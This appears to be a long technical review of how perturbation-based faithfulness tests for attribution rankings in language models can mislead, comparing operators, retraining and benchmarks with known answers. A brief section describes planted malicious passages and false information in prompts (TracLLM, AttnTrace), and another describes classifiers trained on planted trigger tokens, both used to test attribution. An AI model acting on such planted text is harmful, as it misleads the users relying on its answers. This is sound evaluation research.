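Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that for a single trained model, the investigator's change to the input certainly caused the fall, so the heading's score is not a measurement error. They object to how people interpret importance scores. People take a score to show what the model has learned from its data to treat as evidence, but on inputs unlike that data, the model's response depends much more on chance factors such as the random numbers its training started from.

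They give the example of BERT (2018) trained to classify single words as positive or negative. Replacing the word with a mask token always gives the same prediction, but the classification data never taught the model what to predict for a mask token. Each word's importance score is the difference between the model's prediction for that word and its prediction for the mask token. More generally, a model can respond differently to perturbed and natural inputs, so a ranking may miss what drives its behaviour on natural inputs.

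Hase and colleagues also measured how much different operators disrupt a model. They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa (2019) on two datasets, removed the same random words in five ways, and recorded the loss of accuracy. Accuracy fell least when they replaced words with the mask token or set the model's attention to ignore them. With RoBERTa on film reviews, deleting words lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than ignoring them. Replacing words with ones that another model considered likely, and averaging the predictions over these replacements, regularly lowered accuracy by over 10 points more than the best method.

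That last result is surprising, because likely words should produce the most natural text. But accuracy is an imperfect measure of how unnatural a text is. Replacing "brilliant" with "dull" leaves a normal sentence, and the model should change its answer.

### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The investigator ranks the features of every training and test example, removes, say, the top 10% from each, and trains a new model on the altered training examples. A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better ranking. Because the new model has learned from altered examples, the alteration alone should no longer lower its accuracy much.

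They supported the method with artificial data that had 16 features, of which only four contained information about the label. The worst possible ranking put the other 12 first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as the test removed those 12, so the worst ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until the test began removing the four informative features.

The same experiment shows that a faithfulness test that retrains the model can miss features the original model used. All 16 features shared a source of noise about ten times as strong as the signal. The best linear model uses the 12 uninformative features to estimate this noise and subtract it from the other four. The original model therefore depended on those 12 features, and the test without retraining correctly showed a fall in accuracy. The retrained model could cancel the noise using only the four informative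 features, so ROAR identified the features needed to predict the label rather than those the original model used. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the one that produced the ranking, but argue that a fall in accuracy makes it very likely that the removed features were informative to the original model.

Redundancy causes another problem. If every set of notes gives the day twice, a model retrained without one copy learns to use the other. Accuracy hardly changes, so the test doesn't reward a ranking that correctly put a copy of the day first. Recursive ROAR, a version for text, recalculates the ranking after each round of removal. Once the first copy is gone, the second can rank first, and accuracy falls when the next round removes it.

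Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, object that even the recursive version requires repeated training, evaluates a retrained model instead of the original, and leaks the correct label. For example, suppose a ranking tends to pick the first words of positive reviews and the last words of negative ones. The retrained model can then predict the label from the position of the gaps, so its accuracy stays high and the ranking looks worse than it is.

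A ranking can also look better than it is. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred the importance maps of image classifiers without using the model or the image. This cannot add information about the model, yet two kinds of blurring improved the ROAR score in 74 and 76 of 81 comparisons, respectively. Blurring produces solid patches, and removing a patch destroys more information than removing the same number of scattered pixels. On photographs of birds, a retrained model had 71% accuracy when half the pixels were removed at random, but 28% when the same number were removed as one random rectangle. Tests on text may have a similar bias, since a missing sentence is harder to reconstruct than the same number of scattered words.

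### One ranking, two operators

*ICE* changes the perturbation operator without retraining the model. It tests seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters: GPT-2 (2019), Mistral 7B (2023), Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 7B and DeepSeek 7B (all 2024), and LFM2 2.6B (2025). The four English tasks were judging the sentiment of sentences from film reviews (SST-2) and of whole reviews (IMDB), deciding whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI), and naming the topic of news articles (AG News). For up to 500 examples per task, the test kept the top 20% of tokens and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens drawn from other examples. The replacement operator, called retrieval infill, keeps the text at its original length and uses a blacklist to exclude some tokens that would give away a label.

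The test then calculates how much of the prediction survives:

retention = (score with the top tokens − score with no text) / (score with the full text − score with no text).

In the paper's example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive-sentiment score of 0.78 and an empty text 0.50. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72 under deletion, so retention is (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50), or 79%. Under infill, where the kept words appear among unrelated ones, the score is 0.61 and retention is 39%.

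We can't judge the ranking from either percentage alone, because two other words might have done as well. The test therefore draws 50 random sets of tokens of the same size and perturbs them the same way. The win rate is the share of these sets that the ranking beats, which in the example is 92% under deletion and 68% under infill. Perturbing random sets also damages the text, so the comparison cancels out much of the shared damage, but not unequal damage such as the effect of the missing heading in the budget notes.

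*ICE* treats a win rate above 55% as positive evidence of faithfulness. For rankings based on attention, switching from deletion to infill moved the result across that line in 5 of 28 combinations of model and task:

| Model and task | Win rate, deletion | Win rate, infill |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, e-SNLI | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | 60.6% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B, SST-2 | 62.2% | 53.9% |
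| LFM2 2.6B, AG News | 57.0% | 51.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IMDB | 52.5% | 75.3% |

The first row has the largest gap, 44 points. Its attention ranking looks excellent under deletion but does worse than random tokens under infill, even though the ranking, model and examples are the same in both tests. A gradient ranking for the same model and task scored 83.7% and 83.4%, so which of the two methods looks better also depends on the operator.

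Most changes were much smaller. The win rate moved by less than 3 points in half of the 28 combinations, and by more than 10 in only four. Some of the five reversals may be partly due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the 86.4% figure extends about 4 points each way. If the other intervals are similarly wide, sampling error could explain the 5.9-point change for LFM2.

The direction of the change often depended on the length of the text. Deletion gave higher win rates in about two thirds of the combinations with short texts. Infill gave higher win rates for most models on whole film reviews, perhaps because deleting 80% of a long review leaves a very degraded input. But infill can also produce unnatural text, such as "gorgeous a seductive an" for the example sentence. The replacements can also introduce new evidence about the label. An audit of 490 examples found label-related tokens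 in 3.7% of them, and the blacklist for news articles contained no topic words. When the two operators disagree, there is therefore no reason to assume that infill is right.

Which operator suits a model also depends on how the model was trained. Mask tokens disrupted BERT and RoBERTa relatively little, and both were trained to fill in masked words. GPT-2 was not trained this way. In a smaller test, its attention rankings had a win rate of 60% under deletion but only 13% when either of two special tokens replaced the words.

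When *ICE* compared rankings with random tokens under deletion, 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and ranking method had win rates below 50%, which it calls anti-faithful. Fourteen of the 18 used gradient rankings. For one sentence containing "gorgeous", "witty" and "seductive", the gradient ranking put "a" first and beat none of the random sets. But a random ranking would win about half the time, so the six rankings with win rates between 47% and 50% are better described as uninformative than as worse than random.

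Without a random baseline, such failures can be hard to notice. *ICE* also compares its win rates with ordinary comprehensiveness on ten larger models and six reasoning tasks, removing steps in the model's written reasoning instead of tokens in the prompt. The two measures disagreed in 53 of 120 comparisons. In 49 of those, comprehensiveness was above 0.5 but the win rate was 55% or lower. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on one task, comprehensiveness was 0.95 and the win rate was 19%. Removing the chosen steps did a lot of damage, but removing random steps usually did at least as much. The number of disagreements depends on the two thresholds, and a stricter threshold for comprehensiveness would have produced fewer false positives.

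*ICE* recommends using at least two operators and treating agreement between them as strong evidence, but its check of that advice is weak. The negative examples are four cases in which the gradient ranking chose a word such as "a". *ICE* calls these choices wrong because such a word should not matter to sentiment. That is a judgement of plausibility, and *ICE* found almost no correlation between its win rates and human judgements of which words matter. It chose the positive examples partly because the operators agreed on them, so they are not independent evidence that agreement is reliable.

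These results are about attention and gradient rankings. They show how much the result of a deletion test can depend on the operator, but they are only indirect evidence about rankings built by perturbation, such as those from ContextCite or leave-one-out. An appendix does test one such method, LIME, on BERT. LIME's top tokens preserved more of the prediction than those of three other methods on SST-2 and e-SNLI, but less than all three on two reading comprehension datasets. The appendix does not show whether LIME's results change with the operator.

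Investigators often test a ranking with the same perturbation method they used to build it. To see how much the ranking's success depends on this, they can build one ranking with deletion and another with infill, then test each with both methods. If a ranking beats random rankings only when tested with the method used to build it, it probably reflects that method as much as the model.

### Making gaps familiar to the model

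If the problem is that a model has never learned from incomplete text, one solution is to train it on some. Hase and colleagues added a copy of every training example, with the same label and 50% to 95% of the words hidden at random. Accuracy on complete text fell by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets. On text with missing words, accuracy was up to 22.9 points higher than after ordinary training, and the differences between operators almost disappeared.

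They then compared ranking methods on the ordinary and mask-trained versions of BERT. The table gives comprehensiveness in percentage points for LIME and for Integrated Gradients, which is based on the model's slopes:

| Dataset | LIME, ordinary model | LIME, mask-trained | Integrated Gradients, ordinary model | Integrated Gradients, mask-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 82.2 | 75.3 | 34.0 | 43.2 |
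| BoolQ | 52.0 | 36.3 | 16.8 | 12.2 |
| Evidence Inference | 47.6 | 34.0 | 26.5 | 20.9 |
| FEVER | 33.9 | 22.1 | 17.8 | 13.7 |
| MultiRC | 39.8 | 28.6 | 15.5 | 11.8 |

LIME's scores fell by about 30% on four of the datasets. Hase and colleagues attribute such falls to how easily strange inputs push a model's confidence to 0 or 1. As Edin and colleagues warned, the two versions are different models with different possible scores, so the lower scores do not show that LIME explained the mask-trained models less well. Comparing methods is more informative. LIME beat Integrated Gradients on every dataset before and after mask training, so its lead does not depend on the gaps being unfamiliar to the model. LIME may still benefit from using the same operator as the test.

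Not every result stayed the same when the model was trained on masked inputs. On SNLI, a method called Anchors had better sufficiency than LIME with the ordinary model (11.9 against 20.0, where lower is better), but LIME did better with the mask-trained model (27.1 against 31.0).

Madsen and colleagues extended the idea to all levels of masking. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 16 datasets, masking half of each training batch at random rates from 0% to 100% and leaving the other half intact. They then tested whether masked text was still out of distribution by comparing the model's activations on masked test examples with those on randomly masked validation examples. After ordinary fine-tuning, the test often flagged masked text as out of distribution. After masked fine-tuning it rarely did, except for some completely masked texts, though passing the test doesn't prove that a masked text is in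 distribution.

They then removed words in the order given by each ranking, recalculated the ranking after every step, and measured how much faster performance fell than under random removal. A larger number is better:

| Ranking | SST-2 | bAbI-2 (reasoning puzzles) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, signed | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Integrated Gradients, signed | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Leave-one-out, absolute | 16.6 | 28.5 |
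| Integrated Gradients, absolute | 13.7 | 29.1 |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that methods based on masking are consistently the most faithful. That holds on SST-2, but on bAbI-2 the two methods score about the same, and on both datasets the choice between signed and absolute scores matters more than the choice of method. Leave-one-out also has an advantage because it uses the same masks as the test. Madsen and colleagues did not run the test on ordinary RoBERTa because they considered it invalid there, so we cannot tell from the experiment how much masked fine-tuning improved the rankings.

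RoBERTa's original training already included some masks, whereas models that generate text from left to right are usually trained without them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* includes masks in the initial training of Steerling-8B (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model that generates text by restoring masked tokens. The training covers every rate of masking, so the model learns that a mask means there is no information at that position. Its average benchmark performance was within about 10% of open models trained with two to sixteen times as much computation.

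Mask training makes scores based on masks easier to interpret, but inputs with deleted text remain unfamiliar to the model, and redundancy remains a problem. It also helps only people who can train the model and are willing to deploy the mask-trained version. If they explain the mask-trained copy but deploy the original, they face the main objection to ROAR, that results from a retrained model may not hold for the original.

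### Adjusting the evaluator or its output

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, test rankings on a different model from the original but try to keep the difference small. They fine-tune one copy of the model on randomly masked examples and use it to evaluate every ranking, rather than retraining for each method. Because the masks are random, they cannot leak the label through the ranking. The test removes only a random portion of the top-ranked features, never more than the fine-tuning removed.

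To check the test, Zheng and colleagues replaced more and more of one explanation with noise, so they knew the correct order of the resulting rankings. For one set of explanations of an image classifier, the correlation between the known order and the accuracy left after removal should have been −1. The ordinary removal test gave +0.81 and ROAR gave +0.99, so both put the explanations in almost the reverse order. F-Fidelity gave −0.60. On two text datasets with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads words in sequence, the ordinary test already recovered the order almost perfectly, so F-Fidelity could hardly improve on it.

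The text result is encouraging for ordinary deletion tests, but the noise increased in steps of 20%, and two real methods may differ by much less. *ICE* also objects that F-Fidelity shows how a ranking would perform if the model understood incomplete text, while an auditor needs to know about the model in use.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, leave the model's parameters alone and correct its output. Their concern is missingness bias, a systematic shift towards certain answers when parts of the input are missing. In their example, a model detects a tumour in a complete brain scan but predicts "healthy" after they black out irrelevant areas, although the tumour is still visible. Their method, MCal, takes the model's raw scores z for the possible answers and computes

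corrected scores = Wz + b.

It fits W and b so that the corrected prediction for a damaged input matches the model's prediction for the complete one. For a question with four possible answers, W and b contain only 20 numbers in total. The bias grows as more of the input is removed, so Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each removal rate.

They tested the correction on scans, tables of medical data, and medical exam questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B (2024), but they show better LIME and SHAP explanations only for brain scans. Even that improvement is hard to interpret because it was measured by sufficiency. MCal trains the corrected model to keep its original prediction when parts of the input are missing, which should improve sufficiency even for a random ranking.

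For rankings of prompts, the benefit may be small. If the correction only adds a constant to the log-odds for a given number of missing sentences, like the extra fall of 2 per missing sentence in the budget notes but in reverse, all the leave-one-out scores move by the same amount and their order stays the same. The correction also cannot account for the unequal damage from deleting a heading, because it uses only the model's output and not the text. In its full form, it is impractical for free text. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, W would contain some 16 billion numbers, twice as many as the model has parameters.

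### Realistic edits by another model

Another way to avoid damaged text is to rewrite the prompt so that it still reads normally. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o (2024) list the concepts in a question and write new versions with one concept removed or given a different value. They collected 50 replies to each version and measured how much the distribution of answers changed. They wanted to check whether models' explanations mention the concepts that influenced their answers, but the measured effects are also importance scores for the concepts.

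In one question, a low-income man and a rich man were helping with a bake sale, and the low-income man asked for help with measurements while the rich man checked the oven. The models had to answer which of them was "generally incompetent". GPT-3.5 (2023), GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) nearly always answered that this could not be determined. When the edit removed any mention of wealth, both GPT models frequently chose the man who asked for help. When the edit swapped the men's wealth, GPT-3.5 became more than twice as likely to choose the man who asked for help, who was now the rich one. Claude's answers hardly changed in either case.

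Removing any mention of wealth tests whether mentioning it matters at all, and this apparently made the GPT models more cautious. Swapping the men's wealth tests whether it matters which man is rich. For GPT-4o, the overall score for wealth was 0.64, against 0.03 for what the men were doing, so wealth ranks first by a wide margin. Readers still need to know which edits went into that ranking.

Realistic edits depend on the judgement of the model that writes them. Matton and colleagues report occasional mistakes by GPT-4o and cases in which the method failed because concepts were correlated. For medical questions they used only removals, because it is hard to say what a small change to a test result should mean. Because of the cost, they used only 30 questions per dataset. For ranking the sentences of a long prompt, rewriting may be most useful as a second check on the few sentences that deletion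 ranks highest.

### Are perturbation tests unreliable for language models?

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) rejects perturbation-based faithfulness tests for large language models altogether, arguing that they are unreliable. The paper is about explanations that models write about themselves, but its reasons would apply equally to tests of importance rankings.

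They point out that a model can give different replies to the same prompt, and that a change as small as a missing comma can alter its answer. An investigator can handle variation between replies by scoring a fixed reply or averaging over repeated ones, but sensitivity to wording is harder to deal with. When *ICE* reworded the instruction for SST-2, the win rate of GPT-2's attention ranking fell from 73% to 43%. Switching operators caused a smaller change in 27 of the 28 combinations. GPT-2 was only slightly better than guessing with those instructions, so stronger models may be less sensitive to wording. Still, a result that depends on one wording of the instruction is weak evidence, and it is easy to repeat a test with several.

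Herrewijnen and colleagues also say that these tests assume each part of the input contributes independently, but that is an assumption of rankings that add up separate scores, not of the tests. Removing several sentences together measures their joint effect, however they interact. This is how the fall of 9 showed that the zeros for the two copies of the day were misleading.

They also object that a model may ignore the text and answer from its own knowledge, so removing the supposedly important words changes nothing. But they acknowledge that this result can be evidence against the explanation. If the answer is just as probable without those words, there is reason to doubt that it depended on them.

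Their warning about unnatural text is the best supported. Altered prompts can trigger refusals, and prompts written by another model can contain patterns that influence the answer. The 44-point gap for Llama 3.2 shows how misleading a single operator can be. Yet 23 of the 28 verdicts in the same study stayed the same when the operator changed, and LIME kept its lead in comprehensiveness after mask training. Together, these results are good evidence against relying on one deletion score without a random baseline, but they do not justify discarding perturbation tests. However, the two-operator comparison in *ICE* stops at 8 billion parameters, and larger models may respond to damaged text differently.

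## Tests in which the right answer is known

Testing a ranking with a second perturbation operator can show that the result is fragile, but not which parts of the prompt the model used. To know that, researchers have to arrange it in advance, either by training a model to depend on a particular word or by building a prompt in which one passage determines the answer. They then check whether the ranking puts that word or passage first.

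### Planted shortcuts

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, trained text classifiers to rely on made-up words. A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data but may fail elsewhere, such as calling a film review negative whenever it contains "3 out of 10". They planted three kinds:

- Single token: the marker #0 means label 0, and #1 means label 1.
- Token in context: the marker determines the label only if another special token is also present.
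- Ordered pair: both markers are present, and the one that comes first determines the label.

They inserted the markers into copies of film reviews and Wikipedia comments and labeled the copies by the rule, whatever the text was about. The copies made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token rules, they also put single special tokens into ordinary examples without changing the labels, so that the models would learn not to rely on one token alone.

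They then verified that the models used the shortcuts. Models trained on the mixed data labelled at least 99.7% of new shortcut examples correctly. Models of the same types trained without the markers got 50%, the same as guessing, so nothing else in the text could have revealed the label.

The measure was precision, the share of the top-ranked tokens that belonged to the shortcut. It used the top token for the first rule and the top two for the others. These are the results for the short film reviews in SST-2:

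| Model | Shortcut | LIME | Gradient size | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (2018) | Single token | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| BERT (2018) | Token in context | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| BERT (2018) | Ordered pair | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| LSTM | Single token | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| LSTM | Token in context | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| LSTM | Ordered pair | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.92 |

The accuracy of both gradient methods depended heavily on the type of model. Gradient size was almost perfect for BERT but found only about half of the two-token shortcuts in the LSTM. Multiplying the gradient by the input did much better on the LSTM than on BERT. LIME, the only perturbation method in the test, was more consistent. Across all three datasets, it found single-token shortcuts at least 98% of the time, but its precision on two-token shortcuts ranged from 0.59 to 0.88.

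Using more perturbed texts removed only some of LIME's errors. For BERT and the ordered pair in long film reviews, precision rose from 0.44 with 100 perturbed texts to 0.70 with 1,000, and then only to 0.71 with 3,000. Precision also depended on the operator. Replacing words with the "unknown word" token gave 0.88 for the token in context on SST-2, compared with 0.62 for BERT's mask token. Bastings and colleagues suggest this is because the unknown-word token appeared during fine-tuning and the mask token did not. On average, deleting words did worse than either replacement.

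In about half of the shortcut examples, the review's own sentiment would agree with the planted label. Removing a marker might then leave the prediction unchanged because the remaining text still supports it, as when one of the duplicate budget notes is deleted. Bastings and colleagues repeated the test with markers that always contradicted the original label and got very similar results, so this redundancy does not explain the misses.

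The verification is less conclusive for pairs than for single tokens. High accuracy shows that a model uses the shortcut, but not that it relies equally on both tokens. If a model relied mainly on the first token of the pair, a ranking that put only that token near the top could be faithful and still get a precision of 0.5.

### One example that settles the rule

A large language model can learn a rule from examples in its prompt, without further training. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) uses prompts in which one example determines the rule. In one task, most examples turn two letters into four, as in "aa → aaaa", which fits both "add two letters" and "double the letters". A single example, "vvv → vvvvv", shows that the rule is to add two, so a good ranking should put it at or near the top.

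Ye and colleagues tested six models with 2 to 27 billion parameters from the Llama 2 (2023), Gemma 2 (2024) and Mistral (2023) families, after fine-tuning each on the tasks. They scored only questions that the models answered correctly. Input erasure, a form of leave-one-out that blocks the model's attention to one example at a time, was generally better at finding the decisive example than attention weights, gradients or asking the model which example mattered. They acknowledge that this result is partly due to the test's design, because they built the tasks so that removing the decisive example would make the rule ambiguous.

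Even so, erasure often missed it. To find out why, they removed the decisive example and checked how often Gemma 2 2B still gave the right answer:

| Choice of rules | Still right when the first rule is correct | Still right when the second rule is correct | Erasure ranks the decisive example first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter in a fixed position, or the odd one out | 98.0% | 0.5% | 56.0% |
| Verb ending in "-ing", or "The" at the start | 98.0% | 2.0% | 50.0% |
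| Contains an adjective, or is in title case | 68.5% | 31.5% | 51.1% |
| Add letters, or multiply them | 34.5% | 65.5% | 92.2% |

In the first two rows, the model nearly always defaults to the first rule when the examples leave the choice open. That rule is correct in half of the questions, and in those the model doesn't need the decisive example. Erasure finds the example in about half of all questions, as would be expected if it detects the example only when the model needs it. In the last row, the model has no strong default, and erasure nearly always succeeds. The third row fits this explanation less well, because the default is also fairly weak there but erasure does no better than in the second row.

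Ye and colleagues treat these misses as a flaw in erasure. But if the model would have applied the same rule without the example, a score near zero is correct, because the example made no difference to that answer. The experimenters knew which example was informative, but the model may not have needed it.

### Planted passages

Tests on long prompts often use passages written by an attacker. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, put malicious text among genuine documents and measured how much of it a ranking found. They used 13 kinds of attack and six models, including Llama 3.1 8B (2024). Their method scores groups of passages, discards the groups with the lowest scores, splits each remaining group in half and repeats. It found 89% of the malicious passages in one attack on questions from Google searches.

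They point out that leave-one-out can miss an attacker's text when a genuine document gives the same answer, just as it misses the duplicated day in the budget notes. The opposite method, which gives the model one passage at a time, fails when an answer depends on two facts together. For example, a model needs both "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie" to tell that Alice is taller than Charlie.

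Shapley values cover both situations, but Wang and colleagues argue that averaging lowers a passage's score by including the many combinations in which it adds nothing, so they average only the largest contributions, for example the top 20%. For the budget notes, averaging the largest third of the contributions over all six orders gives A and B 7.5 each and C 4, compared with Shapley values of 3.5, 3.5 and 3. This brings the scores closer to those from the rule that takes the maximum contribution, and makes them more sensitive to measurement error for the same reason.

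*AttnTrace* (2025) reports better results from attention weights than from perturbation. On HotpotQA questions with planted false information, its precision and recall were both 0.95. The best of the other methods, which included leave-one-out, Shapley values, ContextCite and TracLLM, reached 0.80 on both.

These tests measure how well a method finds an attacker's text. That is useful, but it tests faithfulness less directly, because the label records who wrote a passage, not whether the reply depended on it. If an attacker planted the same false claim several times, leave-one-out would fail the test, even though each low score would correctly measure the effect of removing that one passage.

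### When a document repeats its evidence

Ordinary documents also repeat facts, and *One Fact, Many Places* measures how often. In one of its examples, the answer to a question about an election survey is 92%. The benchmark marks a chart on page 7 as the evidence, but the same figure also appears in the text on that page and in a chart and a sentence on page 34.

The researchers checked two benchmarks of questions about long documents with text and charts. In MMLongBench-Doc, 19.5% of the questions tested had an exact copy of a required fact outside the marked evidence. In MMDocRAG, which supplies 15 candidate passages and images per question, an unmarked candidate was enough to establish a required fact in 28% of questions. The language model Claude annotated the questions, and two people independently checked 60 of them. They found copies that Claude had missed. Correcting for this raises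 both rates to roughly a third, although the correction is based on few questions. Copies were most common in financial reports, where 54% of questions had one, and least common in tutorial slides, at 4%.

The next experiment covered the evidence with grey boxes, or with a "masked" label for the model that read text. Each prompt had six pages and always included a copy. The table shows how many correct answers stayed correct:

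| Model | Correct answers tested | Marked location masked | All known copies masked | Facts without a copy, marked location masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B (2025) | 29 | 86.2% | 31.0% | 15.7% |
| InternVL3 8B (2025) | 26 | 76.9% | 30.8% | 20.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (2026) | 32 | 93.8% | 53.1% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3 4B, text only (2025) | 25 | 76.0% | 20.0% | 11.4% |

Covering only the marked location left 30 of GPT-6.1 Sol's 32 answers unchanged, while covering every known copy of the fact left 17 unchanged. For the 13 answers that changed only when every copy was covered, testing one location would make the evidence look unimportant, although the answers depended on the fact. Covering random lines of the same total area changed 4% to 10% of answers, so damage to the page explains little of the effect.

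Some of the 17 survivors had other sources. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 9% of the questions without seeing the document. It also failed a validity check that the researchers had set beforehand. When a fact had no known copy and the model could not answer from memory, at most 20% of answers should have survived masking, but 28.4% did. InternVL3 narrowly failed the same check. The answers survived mainly because the fact was still visible somewhere, often in a picture. Such answers survive both kinds of mask, so they reduce the measured effect of copies.

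The same study ran ContextCite on the text-only Qwen3 4B, using 128 ablations per prompt. The marked passage had an average score of 32.8 when it was the only source of the fact and 10.1 when the prompt contained a copy. The copies' combined score averaged 30.6, so the total credit was nearly the same but was divided among them. Theory predicts a split of about this size, with each of two interchangeable copies getting half of the full score and each of three getting a quarter.

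The split pushed the marked passage down the ranking, from an average best rank of 2.7 to 13.0. The second figure is uncertain (95% interval 3.0 to 29.4), and the rankings were not very stable, since scores from 64 and 128 ablations had a rank correlation of only 0.46. The evidence that credit was divided is therefore stronger than the evidence for exactly how far the passage fell.

### The region, the fact and the source

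*One Fact, Many Places* separates three questions that a single importance score tends to blur:

- Is this region necessary? Remove it alone and see whether the answer changes.
- Does the answer depend on the fact? Remove every copy of the fact.
- Which copy did the model read? No combination of removals can settle this.

Suppose the model took the day in the budget notes entirely from sentence A and would have used sentence B only if A were missing. Each removal would then have the same result as it would if the model had used B first or combined the two.

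Changing the day in A to Thursday would show which sentence the answer follows, but the model would then have to resolve a conflict that the original prompt did not contain. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) make this objection to experiments in which the prompt contradicts what the model remembers, because these experiments mix up where an answer comes from with how the model handles disagreement.

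Testing whether a model depends on a fact requires first finding the fact's copies. The study of repeated evidence tried to automate this by having a vision-language model write down the fact, search for passages that might repeat it, and check each one. Masking the passages it found closed about 78% of the gap between masking one location and masking every annotated copy, although the method found only about half of the pages with copies. Masking every block that contained the same key words or numbers removed the answers at least as effectively, but it covered three times the area, and only about a quarter of the extra blocks were real copies.

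### Knowledge already in the weights

A second copy can also be in the model's weights, where no edit to the prompt can change it. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, researchers at Aalto University fine-tuned three models on cybersecurity texts to create this situation, and compared the rankings before and after fine-tuning.

Their dataset has 1,987 multiple-choice questions. Each comes with six passages, three from the fine-tuning texts and three from held-out texts. GPT-4o (2024) helped choose relevant passages and joined them into one readable document. When the models answered without the passages, fine-tuning raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B (2024) from 42.2% to 76.6% and that of Qwen3 8B (2025) from 53.8% to 96.8%, so the models clearly learned something useful for answering the questions.

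The study uses four measures. The first, called CAC, compares the rankings before and after fine-tuning, with most weight on the top places:

CAC = (1 − ρ) × Σ ρ^(d−1) × (share of the top d passages that both rankings have in common), summed over depths d.

With ρ = 0.5, the top place alone gets half the weight. Identical rankings score 1.

The second measure, BCS, tests the top passages on the original model. It combines the share of the context's benefit that the top passages provide alone with the share lost when they are removed:

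BCS = √(share recovered × share lost).

The benefit here is the gain in correct answers, not in the probability of a reply. The third measure, APS, is the harmonic mean of CAC and BCS, so a method needs both to do well. The fourth, SSP, is the share of passages that a method correctly labels as fine-tuned or new. The results for the first two were:

| Method | CAC: Llama 3 8B | CAC: Qwen3 8B | CAC: Qwen3 32B | BCS, top passage: Llama 3 8B | BCS, top passage: Qwen3 8B | BCS, top passage: Qwen3 32B |
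|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.17 |

TracLLM chose the most useful passage for every model, but its ranking changed as much as any other method's. On APS, the methods scored between 0.20 and 0.48. TokenShapley compares the model's internal representations of the reply and the context, while the other three methods remove text. After fine-tuning, TokenShapley's scores changed only slightly, but the other three methods' scores moved towards lower values.

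The study concludes that attribution is unfaithful when the model has already learned what the context contains. The rankings certainly changed a lot. Several of the CAC results are barely above 0.33, which is about the average for two unrelated orderings of six passages.

But learned knowledge may not be the whole reason. If fine-tuning had pushed the three learned passages to the bottom of the ranking and left everything else in order, CAC would average about 0.54, assuming the original ranking favoured neither group. Eleven of the twelve values in the table are lower, so the order must have changed in other ways as well. Sampling noise, different answers from the two models, or general effects of fine-tuning could contribute. A comparison with models fine-tuned on unrelated text would help to separate these causes.

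The BCS values for Llama may also depend on very few questions. For the three removal methods, the shares used to calculate them are all multiples of one eighth, to within rounding, as they would be if the full context had added only eight correct answers. In that case, a single question could noticeably change a method's score.

### Is a low score wrong?

The Aalto researchers want a passage that supports the answer to keep its score whether or not the model also knows the fact. The opposing view is that a contributive score describes a particular model. If the model learns a fact and gives the same reply without the passage, the passage is less necessary and its score should fall. On this view, a faithful method should produce the shift towards lower scores after fine-tuning, and TokenShapley's steadier scores may reflect insensitivity to the change.

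In support of this reading, the same study found that on three ordinary datasets with Llama 3 8B, ContextCite's predictions of how random deletions would affect the reply had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 with the actual effects. A method can therefore accurately predict how removing text affects a model and still rank passages differently once the model has learned more.

The opposing view also explains the result for SSP, on which every method scored close to 0.5, the level of guessing. The test uses only questions that the fine-tuned model answers correctly with no context, so it may not need any of the six passages, including the three it had never seen. The correct labels record which collection each passage came from, while a deletion score measures how much the reply depends on that passage. The near-random results show that deletion scores cannot identify a passage's origin, but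 not that they are wrong about the effects of deletion.

However, a low score doesn't establish that the model ignored the passage. The model may have used the passage when it was there, but been able to answer from memory when it was removed. A fact stored in the weights is harder to detect than a second copy in the prompt. Shapley values and ContextCite can credit both copies in a prompt, but the weights are present in every rerun, so no rule for combining the results can show what the model would have done without its memory.

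A model's internal activations may show whether it recalled an answer or read it in the prompt. Brink and colleagues built prompts that left a model only one source for a name. If the model could recall the name unaided, they removed it from the passage, and if not, they left it in. They then trained small classifiers to tell recall from reading using these activations. The best reached an F1 score of about 0.96 on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B (2023 to 2024), while classifiers that saw only the text reached 0.65 to 0.68. This suggests that recalling and reading produce different activations, so it makes sense to ask which one a model used. But no training example offered both sources, and when both are available, there is no known answer to check the classifier against.

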